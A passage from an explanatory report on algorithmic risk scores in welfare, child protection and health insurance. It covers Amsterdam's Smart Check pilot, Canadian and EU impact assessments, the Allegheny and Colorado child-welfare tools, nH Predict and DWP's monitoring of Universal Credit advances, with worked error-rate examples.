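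On the test data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, as the city wanted, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as one would expect from Chouldechova's equation. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this gap widened too. The city had not checked the results for parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women.

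### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences for applicants. The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was probably too low, which fits the difference between the training data and ordinary applications. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may have been chance. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22% more often than men, but a gap at least that large would occur in about 15% of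 such pilots even if the model treated both sexes alike.

It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center account says a person reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old screening, so no direct comparison was possible. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results on other applicants.

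The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot would stop. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the model in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists it as out of use. After a change in September 2025, the entry still said that the model could assess applications better than staff and treated most groups more equally.

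### A failed model or a successful safeguard

One can read the episode as a success for testing. The city decided what it would measure, ran a short trial and stopped when the results were bad. Rotterdam, by contrast, never ran its own bias check.

De Zwart thinks the idea was wrong from the start and that no technical adjustment could have fixed it. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead and spent an estimated €535,000. One city councillor suggested that the money could have paid for staff to contact people in person. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

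Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping it returned the work to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by 2025.

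Berkers and Chen have a point about bias, but the case for stopping didn't depend on bias alone. If a model leads to more investigations but is right no more often than staff, it harms applicants without any benefit, even if every difference between groups was due to chance. The pilot was therefore a useful safeguard, though it was expensive and came late. The city could have learned most of the same things by running the model alongside its caseworkers without letting the scores affect anyone.

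### Impact assessments in Canada

Before the pilot, Amsterdam completed several impact assessments (written reviews of whom a system could harm and how), including one on data protection and one on human rights. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte also approved the project. Neither the assessments nor the approvals could show how the model would perform on new applicants. The Participation Council's comments did lead the city to use fewer features and to leave out age.

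Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions, those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk questions cover, for example, who will be affected, how reversible the decision is, whether the algorithm can be explained and what personal data it uses. The other questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and ways to contest a decision.

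Each answer earns points. The maximum risk score is 169, and the percentage of that maximum a system scores determines which of four levels it falls into. The second, third and fourth levels start above 25%, 50% and 75%. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for protective measures can deduct 15% from its risk score.

Because of this rule, one point can change a system's level. Suppose a fraud-scoring system gets 88 risk points, or 52%, which puts it at Level III. If the department gets 61 points for protective measures, or 79% of the maximum, the system stays at Level III. With 62 points, or just over 80%, the system's risk score drops to about 75, or 44%, and it moves to Level II. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels, so the extra point could remove that requirement.

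The rule for missing information is also odd. A department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for the protective measures, because an unknown measure earns no credit, but on the risk questions a department that knows less about its system can get a lower risk score.

Departments complete the form at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and must publish the final version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* separately requires them to develop processes for testing data and models for unintended bias before launch. For systems at Level II or above, they must also publish a peer review or a summary of one, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

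### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A welfare office with a score like Smart Check would probably have to carry out this assessment, but a betting company that scores its customers for marketing would not.

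The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. Drawing on the developer's instructions, it must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they face. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It must then send the results to the national regulator and update the assessment if the facts change. It can build on an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it.

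Canada's form is mostly a scored questionnaire, while Article 27 requires a written description. A description can capture an unusual harm that no questionnaire mentions, but it is harder to compare with others and easier to keep vague. Article 27 sets no level of error at which a deployer must abandon a system, and it doesn't require deployers to compare the system with current practice. The act originally set August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. Deployers have therefore had little time to show how well the assessments work.

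### Do impact assessments change anything?

Canada's longer experience suggests that many systems never get a published assessment. The public register held 18 assessments in April 2024, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. By then Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, had counted 303 automated tools, 95% of them in federal agencies. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that only 4% of the 303 had a public assessment. They also found few completed assessments in the government's newer register of 409 AI systems.

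Many of the tools only translate documents or help staff search files, and the duty doesn't cover those, so the 4% doesn't measure how often departments break the rule. But a department can also avoid an assessment by how it describes a tool. Canada's immigration department uses software called Chinook to summarize visa applications for officers. The department says Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and makes no decisions. Chinook does not appear by name in the register, although lawyers have complained that officers rely on its summaries instead of reading the full file.

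The quality of completed forms also varies. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined one Canadian assessment, for a tool that reads employee reviews, and found little discussion of why the system might cause harm. Some questions, including whether the stakes of the decision were very high, allowed only a yes or no answer. The government has revised the form several times since introducing it, so some of this criticism may no longer apply.

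*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment for a system that sorts visitor-visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The official documents emphasized transparency and safeguards, but applicants couldn't tell how officers reached decisions and tried to work out the criteria by comparing cases. Long waits disrupted their lives, a harm the assessment barely captured. People who post on Reddit are probably more frustrated than the average applicant. Published assessments do help some people. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a refugee lawyer who uses them to understand how the immigration department's systems affect clients.

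Filling in an impact assessment form can also change what people worry about. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 students assess an imaginary video chatbot in teams, with each team using one of three forms, from Canada's government, a US government council or Microsoft. Afterwards, half of the students had changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect, and average concern about AI had risen from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Several students who used the US council's form, the only one with a question about children, began to worry about them.

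The study was small and had no group that discussed the product without a form, so some of the change may have come from the discussion itself, which took up most of an 80-minute class. Still, it suggests that people look for the harms a form lists, so a form for a fraud score should list delayed payments, home visits and debt. Because it was a class exercise, the study can't show whether an assessment would lead an agency to cancel a system that its managers want.

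### The tests a launch decision needs

Before deciding to launch, an agency needs measurements as well as a form, and it should start by comparing the model, the staff and random selection. Many agencies report only how the model compares with random selection, as DWP did when it said its advances model was about three times as effective as random selection. Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications, 5% of which have a serious problem, and can investigate 700.

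| How the city chooses the 700 | Problems found | Needless investigations |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 35 | 665 |
| With a model three times as good as random | 105 | 595 |
| Using staff who are right in 45% of cases | 315 | 385 |

The model looks less impressive when compared with staff, whose figures here are similar to those in Amsterdam. For a fair comparison, every method must select the same number of people, because a model can always find more problems by flagging more applicants.

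To make the comparison fair, the model and the caseworkers should assess the same applications separately, while the agency continues to act only on the caseworkers' decisions. Investigators then examine every applicant selected by the model, the caseworkers or both, without knowing who was selected by which. Applicants selected only by the model should face no consequences, as in Amsterdam's first trial.

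The investigators also need to check a random sample of applications that neither selected, so that the city can estimate how many problems both missed. If they check 500 of 9,000 unselected applications and find 10 problems, the city can estimate that there are about 180 among all 9,000. To limit the burden on these applicants, investigators should use the files they already have where possible and leave out home visits.

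The agency should set the threshold using these ordinary applications, not old investigations. It should then calculate all the error rates for each group, including combinations such as migrant women and groups it did not try to correct for, such as parents. Before it sees the results, it has to choose which measure it will use to decide whether to launch, and explain why, because afterwards it can nearly always find one that makes the model look fair.

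The trial also has to be large enough to reveal unequal error rates. In the earlier example, where the model wrongly flags 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a city would need about 6,400 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, four times as many as in Amsterdam's pilot. At the pilot's pace, the extra 12 months the team asked for would have been roughly enough, and the team could have used them for a silent trial. For small groups, even a year may produce too few cases. The agency should then publish the range of error rates consistent with the data instead of reporting that it found no bias.

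Before seeing any test results, the agency should write down the conditions the model must meet to launch. For example, it could require that the model find at least 10% more problems than staff do in the same number of investigations, and that no group's false positive rate be more than 1.25 times another's. Someone outside the project team should decide whether the model meets these conditions, because people who have spent years on a model usually want to keep working on it.

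## Putting the score in front of the person who decides

Even a model that passes every launch test will give some people the wrong score. Deployers usually reply that a member of staff makes the final decision and can correct the mistake. The evidence so far is mixed. Doctors who could overrule the American care-management score did little to reduce its racial gap, while human reviewers in the Texas part of the WISeR pilot approved many requests that the AI had not. Whether staff correct wrong scores depends largely on how the deployer presents the scores and treats staff who disagree with them.

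### What staff see and what they may do

A deployer can hide the score from staff to prevent bias, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does with its advances model, but staff can't notice a mistake in a score they never see. Staff who see a high score before opening the file may read the file looking for reasons to agree, while those who see it after deciding may look for reasons to dismiss it.

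Staff may also see the reasons for a score. A nurse who learns that a patient's score is high because of three missed appointments can check whether the patient was in hospital on those days. But staff who know which features affect the score could enter data to produce the result they want.

The deployer must also decide whether the score is advice or a default that takes effect unless someone objects, and how much work it takes to object. Suppose a score flags 100 people for investigation, 60 of them wrongly, and an experienced caseworker would recognize 40 of the 60 mistakes. If agreeing and disagreeing take the same effort, the agency investigates 20 people needlessly. If each disagreement requires a page of explanation and comes up at a monthly meeting, the caseworker may object only in the 10 clearest cases, and the agency investigates 50 people needlessly, though it can still truthfully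 say that a person reviewed every flag.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score since August 2016 to help decide which reports about children to investigate. State law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the law defines it. For the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect, a call screener gathers information and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool shows both of them a risk score from 1 to 20.

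The score predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county didn't investigate, and staff saw the higher of the two scores. Removal is a proxy for serious harm, and it depends on the decisions of investigators and judges as well as on what happened to the child.

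The model uses records the county already holds and does not use race as an input. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first version used demographic details, earlier child-welfare reports, criminal records, publicly funded mental-health and addiction treatment, and use of public benefits. The second version, introduced in November 2018, dropped the benefit records and added birth records. The county said that receiving benefits had been associated with a lower risk score for 45% of families.

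The tool scores every child in the home, but staff see only the highest score. If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a "High Risk Protocol" message instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default and records a reason. Since 2018, staff have seen a low-risk message recommending against investigation for some families with low scores and only older children, but they can investigate these families without special approval. Other families have no default. The investigators who visit the family do not see the score.

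Cheng and colleagues found that between August 2016 and May 2018, supervisors used their power to override the tool and declined to investigate 21% of the children it flagged for mandatory investigation.

### Racial gaps before and after the tool

The most detailed evaluation of the tool's effect on race is by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They studied 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 on which staff had a choice. Their basic calculation compares the racial gap in investigation rates after the launch with the gap before it:

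change in gap = (Black rate − white rate) after − (Black rate − white rate) before

Before the tool's launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. After the launch, this gap shrank by 3.3 points. Among reports with similar characteristics and the same risk score, it shrank by 3.1 points from 6.4. The largest change was among reports with the highest scores, where the gap shrank by 6 points from 9.2. These changes measure the tool's effect only if the gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

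The tool also appears to have narrowed the gap in removals from home within three months. To account for other changes in the county, the researchers subtracted the change in the gap among abuse reports, which the county investigates whatever the score. After this adjustment, the gap fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, though the estimate is only weakly significant.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted two kinds of error: missed cases, in which staff did not investigate and a court removed a child within six months, and needless investigations, which confirmed none of the allegations. The rates below are shares of all reports, so they differ from the false negative and false positive rates used elsewhere in this report.

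| Mistake | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed case | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigation that confirmed nothing | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Missed cases fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children, but the drop in each group was about three per 1,000 reports. When the researchers instead counted an investigation as needless if no removal followed, the rate of needless investigations fell for low and medium scores and rose for the highest scores. This pattern fits a default that sends more of the highest-scoring families to an investigator. It also suggests that the racial gap narrowed partly because the county investigated more high-risk white families, which does not spare Black families an investigation.

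The overall gap in investigations dropped sharply in the first year and then widened again, although the improvement lasted among the highest-scoring reports. The error rates depend on removals and confirmed allegations, which may reflect bias. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, as they disclose. The control group and the long run of data make the study stronger than a before-and-after comparison, but an independent team should repeat it.

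### The score without the staff

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had followed the score alone and investigated every child who scored 15 or more. They found that this policy would have produced a racial gap of 20 points, compared with 9 points for the decisions staff made with the tool.

The county later told the researchers that some of their data contained errors and sent them a corrected set. The researchers reran the whole analysis, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the following investigation rates.

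| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held in the second analysis, but another reversed. In the first analysis, the score alone was more accurate than staff using it (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the second it was less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their data which was more accurate. Any vendor's claim that its model beats human staff by a few points calls for caution, because here a different way of identifying children and excluding cases was enough to reverse the result.

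The comparison puts the score at some disadvantage because the hypothetical policy investigates more families overall, which leaves more room for a gap. But the ratio between the groups was also higher for the score alone (1.36) than for staff (1.16). The mandatory threshold flags far fewer children, and it would have selected 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children.

These results are compatible with those of Rittenhouse and colleagues because that team compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not, while Cheng and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with the tool alone. A score with a large racial gap can still reduce the gap in staff decisions if staff had been treating equally risky families differently. Before the launch, staff investigated high-scoring Black families more often than high-scoring white ones, and the default made that harder. Staff also set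 aside some high scores that rested on a family's long history with public agencies, more often for Black families. The studies disagree more about how much the tool helped. The corrected data show a fall of only 0.7 points between the first and second rows, but they cover a shorter period, count children instead of reports, and don't adjust for differences between cases.

### What it costs to disagree

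Several of the same researchers visited the Allegheny office in 2021 to find out how staff made these decisions. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes their observations and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. Staff often had information that the model didn't. In one case, they overrode a high score because it seemed to come mainly from the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They also discounted repeated reports by separated parents who were using the hotline against each other.

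The screeners knew much less about the tool itself. Before the launch, the county had held community meetings and published detailed documentation, according to *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, an account by the technology company CAI. But the county deliberately told its own staff little about the model so that they couldn't manipulate the inputs. Screeners made a game of guessing the score and reran cases with a family member left out to see what changed. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 on a rerun with no apparent change in the data. Such experiences made some staff distrust scores that may have been sound.

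Overriding a high-risk flag required a written explanation. Staff also knew that an analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings, and some believed there was an unspoken limit. A few said they had agreed with the tool against their own judgement. When staff used the comment field to report a possible mistake, they often got either no answer or an explanation of why the score was right. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed only 13 people, so we can't tell from these accounts how often pressure changed a decision, but they do show that a supervisor's agreement with a flag is weak evidence that the supervisor thought it was correct.

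### Objections from disability and civil-rights groups

Critics also object to the records the tool uses. It can use records of therapy provided through a public programme, but usually not of therapy covered by private insurance. Disability advocates argue that this penalizes parents for seeking treatment. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities. That year the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group objected to features that record whether someone has ever been in jail or in certain county programmes, because a family can never remove them.

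Kawakami and colleagues report that the model gave a small positive weight to substance abuse and a small negative weight to neurotic disorders. This weakens the claim that all mental-health records count against parents, but a parent in treatment for addiction might still reasonably fear that seeking help will raise their score. The studies of race don't resolve this objection either. The county would have to compare error rates for families with and without publicly funded treatment.

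Staff can correct only part of the problem. They can ignore an old diagnosis when they know it no longer matters, but they can't control who gets reported. Black people make up about 13% of the county's population, but about half of the reports involve a Black child.

### How caseworkers talk about a score

Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, were under less pressure to follow a similar tool, and mostly did not follow it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings at which teams discussed 207 reports. Some teams were randomly assigned access to the score and told to discuss the case first, then open the score before deciding.

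If the score matched what the caseworkers had decided, they welcomed it and moved on. They found mid-range scores useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score surprised them, they usually explained it away. They said the tool gave too much weight to old reports or, correctly, that it used no information about the current allegation. They also guessed at causes they couldn't check, such as a parent's drinking.

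The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, a high score led a team to take a second look at a report it had planned to close. They also found no statistical association between scores and decisions. The teams knew they were being recorded. They had also only recently started using the tool, so their habits may have changed since. But the transcripts are better evidence than interviews of what happens when teams decide, and they show that a formal duty to consider a score may have little effect.

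### A trial that measured injuries

A randomized trial in another Colorado county suggests that a score can be worth the money even if nobody follows it. In the trial, reported in *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), the county made a score available for a randomly chosen group of families. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five people read out the allegation, looked at the score if there was one, and then talked until they agreed. They didn't have to use the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

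The researchers linked the children to hospital records from across the state, which avoids judging the tool by the agency's own decisions. Children whose families had a score available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though that estimate is uncertain (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower, a slightly less uncertain result (p = 0.046). In 11% of the cases assigned a score, a temporary fault hid it from staff, and those children did no better than the control group. This makes it more likely that seeing the score caused the improvement.

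Staff did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score gave teams a quick summary of a family's history, which left them more time to consider the new allegation. The meeting notes support this, because teams with a score wrote more about changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills also simulated a policy of choosing which families to investigate by the score alone, and found that staff with the tool probably did better. No county tried that policy, so there are no real outcomes to check the simulation against.

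The findings on race are much less certain. Access to the score seemed to reduce investigations of low-risk Black children, but the sample included only about 170 Black children. Differences in harm between groups also shrank, though chance could explain this.

In both Colorado counties, decisions did not follow the scores, yet children in one county seem to have benefited. Timing may partly explain this. The Douglas County teams looked at the score after reaching a view and used it mainly to check that view, while the teams in the trial looked at it before their main discussion. Nobody has randomly varied the order, though any agency that already has such a tool could do so at little cost.

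Other studies point in a similar direction, though the effects differ. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), a randomized evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, found that supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them. Fewer new reports of maltreatment followed, and the study found no evidence that racial gaps widened. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) compared 121 counties and found that adopting such tools during investigations cut confirmed maltreatment by about 1%, mostly among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children. A fall in confirmed cases could mean fewer mistaken findings or more missed abuse, so the hospital records in the Colorado trial are more informative.

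Vaithianathan helped build the Allegheny tool and led the development of the tools in both Colorado counties, so these results may depend on careful design and on agencies willing to give researchers access. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), a study of another large county, still describes the evidence on real-world practice as limited.

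### nH Predict and the end of nursing care

Child-protection staff have no obvious financial reason to follow a score, but an insurer may. After a hospital stay, many older patients need rehabilitation in a nursing facility, and their insurer decides how long to pay for it. The nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need this care by comparing them with millions of past patients. Its owner, naviHealth, became part of UnitedHealth Group in 2020 and managed this care for many people in UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans, privately run plans within the public insurance programme for older Americans.

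In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued the company. One of them, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke a leg and an ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more, and his family spent about $150,000 on care over the following year. The complaint alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's predictions.

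The health news site STAT reported the same month, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told staff in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length. In 2023 they reportedly tightened the target to 1%. For a stay predicted to last 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to the average across a caseload, a case manager who gave one patient ten extra days would have to cut ten days from other patients' stays. Either way, employees who knew that a patient couldn't yet climb the stairs at home would have had a strong reason not to act on that knowledge.

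UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. It says nH Predict is a guide that helps care providers and families plan for the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Medicare rules already require a doctor or another suitable professional to review a denial made on medical grounds. Even if the company's statement is literally true, the alleged target could still have determined the outcome of many cases, because a doctor who reviews a file sees a recommendation that other employees have prepared.

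The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare had refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. The investigators also obtained minutes about a separate automated system for reviewing requests. In 2021 tests, that system made reviews faster and increased denials. A company committee attributed the increase in denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. UnitedHealth said the Senate report mischaracterized its practices.

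The Senate figures don't show that nH Predict caused the increase. They cover requests to begin care, while the alleged targets concern how long that care lasts. Some insurers also relaxed their approval rules in 2020 because of the pandemic, which may have made that year's rate unusually low.

The complaint says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal and that more than 90% of the denials they appealed were reversed. It calls the reversal rate the tool's error rate, which goes too far, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are less extreme. KFF, a health-policy research group, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests in 2023 and won 81.7% of those appeals at least in part. Of every 1,000 refusals, about 96 were successfully appealed and 883 were never challenged. Insurers therefore learn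 little from appeals about most of their mistakes, and they save money on each mistake that goes unchallenged.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. The judge allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because under the patients' plan documents, clinical staff and doctors were to make the decisions. At the start of 2026 the case was in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, and the allegations about the tool remained unproven.

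### When review corrects a score

Staff in Allegheny and at naviHealth had information that the models lacked, but reviewers also need the time and authority to use such information. Their employer must not set a target for how often they agree with the model. A target leads to patients leaving on the predicted day, and their records then seem to confirm the prediction.

Disagreeing with a score should sometimes take effort. The clearest improvements in Allegheny came among high-scoring reports, where staff had to justify ignoring the flag. Some of those gains might disappear if staff could dismiss it with one click. Requiring a sentence or two of explanation seems reasonable, particularly if the agency also asks for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff agreed. If only disagreement requires an explanation, agreeing becomes the easier choice at the end of a long shift.

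The rate of agreement is a poor measure of the quality of review, since a careful reviewer of a good model and a careless reviewer of a bad one may both agree with the score 95% of the time. A technical fault in Allegheny allowed a better test. It produced some wrong scores for about the first year and a half, and an earlier study cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow those scores. The screeners apparently noticed that something was wrong without knowing the correct score.

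An agency can safely repeat this test with closed cases. Suppose it gives reviewers 100 old files with the real score and 100 with a deliberately wrong one. If they reject 5 of the real scores and 40 of the wrong ones, they are correcting mistakes. If they reject 10 of each, they are disagreeing at random, and the agency shouldn't call their review a safeguard. Reviewers would also improve faster if they learned how their cases turned out, which call screeners in Allegheny almost never did.

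The deployer should also consider what happens when a reviewer does nothing. If a score suggests that a patient needs a nurse, the offer can go out unless someone objects. If it suggests that a patient no longer needs care, payment should continue until a clinician who has examined the patient gives a reason to stop it.

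## Monitoring the score once it is in use

Deployment monitoring means checking a score across thousands of cases after launch. It is necessary because a reviewer who handles one case at a time can't see that a model has started to flag too many older people, or that another department has been using its scores. Monitoring should cover how accurate the score still is, how its errors affect different groups, and what people use it for.

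| Subject | Question | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How many flags are right, and how many cases does the model miss? | Outcomes for flagged people and for a random sample of others |
| Effects on groups | Whom does the model wrongly flag, delay or leave out? | The same outcomes, with each person's age, nationality, disability and so on |
| Actual use | Who saw the score, and what did they do next? | Access logs, later decisions, and a list of everyone who received a copy |

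Misuse can be detected only from records of how people use the score. Suppose doctors at the invented county's clinics start cutting the doses of patients flagged by the overdose score, although the county forbids this. The model may still rank patients as well as before, with the same error rates for men and women, so the data team could report good results every quarter while patients lost their pain treatment. Data teams tend to measure accuracy because they already have the scores and outcomes. The evidence of misuse is scattered among clinic managers, IT staff and outside organizations, and often nobody has the job of putting it together.

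Even accuracy is harder to measure after launch, because acting on a score can change the outcome. Suppose a clinic phones 100 patients whom a model expects to miss their appointments. Without the calls, 40 would have stayed away, but the calls bring in 25 of them. The clinic therefore records 15 missed appointments, and the model seems to have been wrong about 85 patients instead of 60. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it will give similar patients lower risk scores, and the clinic will stop phoning the people whom the calls helped.

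The clinic can avoid this by leaving a small random share of flagged patients without a call and judging the model on them. It is acceptable to withhold a reminder this way, but not an offer of naloxone, so the county should treat the overdose score's measured hit rate (the share of flags that turn out to be right) as a minimum.

### Results for Universal Credit advances

In July 2025 DWP published its first detailed monitoring results for the model that scores requests for advances on Universal Credit. They cover April 2024 to March 2025 and are more informative than the model's transparency record. DWP compares groups by relative likelihood:

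relative likelihood = % of the group with an outcome ÷ % of the comparison group with it

If the model refers 3% of one group's requests to staff and 2% of the comparison group's, the relative likelihood is 1.5. DWP compares each group with the one that has the most requests, such as UK nationals or people aged 35 to 44. It calls a ratio outside the band from 0.80 to 1.25 "notable", the same band that Saleiro and colleagues' toolkit gives when τ is 0.8. It also calculates a 95% confidence interval to check whether chance could explain the difference. An auditor needs both checks because a trivial gap can be statistically significant among a million requests, and a large gap in a very small group can be luck.

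DWP calculated one ratio for how often the model referred requests and another for how often those referrals were correct (the hit rate). DWP counts a referral as correct if a member of staff then refused the advance.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
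| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

All these differences except the 0.97 are statistically significant. DWP warns that the oldest group accounts for only 0.1% of the requests analysed. People over 65 can usually get Universal Credit only through a partner or because the government moved them from an older benefit, so the figure of 49 is weak evidence about older claimants in general.

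DWP has not published the share of requests from people aged 35 to 44 that the model referred, but the ratio between the age groups limits it. If the model referred the oldest group 49.24 times as often, and it can't have referred more than 100% of that group, then it referred at most 100 ÷ 49.24, or about 2%, of the requests from people aged 35 to 44.

### From ratios to people

DWP's ratios don't show how many honest people the model sent for review. Suppose the model refers 2% of requests from UK nationals and 30% of those referrals are correct. It would then refer 4.54% of requests from non-UK nationals (2% × 2.27), and 29.1% of those referrals would be correct (30% × 0.97).

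| Per 10,000 requests | Referred | Rightly referred | Wrongly referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nationals | 200 | 60 | 140 (1.4%) |
| Non-UK nationals | 454 | 132 | 322 (3.2%) |

Non-UK nationals are wrongly referred 2.3 times as often as UK nationals. Other invented rates would give almost the same ratio, because wrong referrals are roughly proportional to total referrals when two groups have nearly equal hit rates. A referral is about as likely to be correct for a non-UK national as for a UK national, but an honest non-UK national is more than twice as likely to be referred. The same conflict appeared in Amsterdam's tests.

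The equal hit rates are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem, since a refusal doesn't prove fraud. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) points out that people the model refers must find and supply additional evidence. A recent migrant may have more trouble producing a tenancy agreement or old bank statements. If staff refuse an advance because papers are missing, DWP's definition appears to count the referral as correct. DWP could check whether refusals were justified by having a second caseworker re-examine a sample, or by counting how many refused claimants ask again and get the money.

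The results for people aged 55 to 65 are the clearest sign of a fault. If the model referred 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44 and 30% of those referrals were correct, it would refer 5.6% of requests from the older group and about 17% of those referrals would be correct. It would wrongly refer 4.6% of the older group's requests, compared with 1.4% of the younger group's. Because older claimants are referred more often and less accurately, choosing a different definition of fairness can't justify the result. DWP could test the model without age, which is a feature because it can affect the size of an advance.

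DWP's test for a good result is too lenient. DWP checks whether the two ratios are consistent, and in practice it treats them as consistent when both are above 1 or both are below it. The model passes for couples because it refers them a little less often and those referrals are also correct less often. But if 30 of every 100 referrals of single people are correct, only about 7 of every 100 referrals of couples are. DWP therefore counts the model as working effectively even though staff are questioning couples on much weaker grounds.

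### What the control sample reveals

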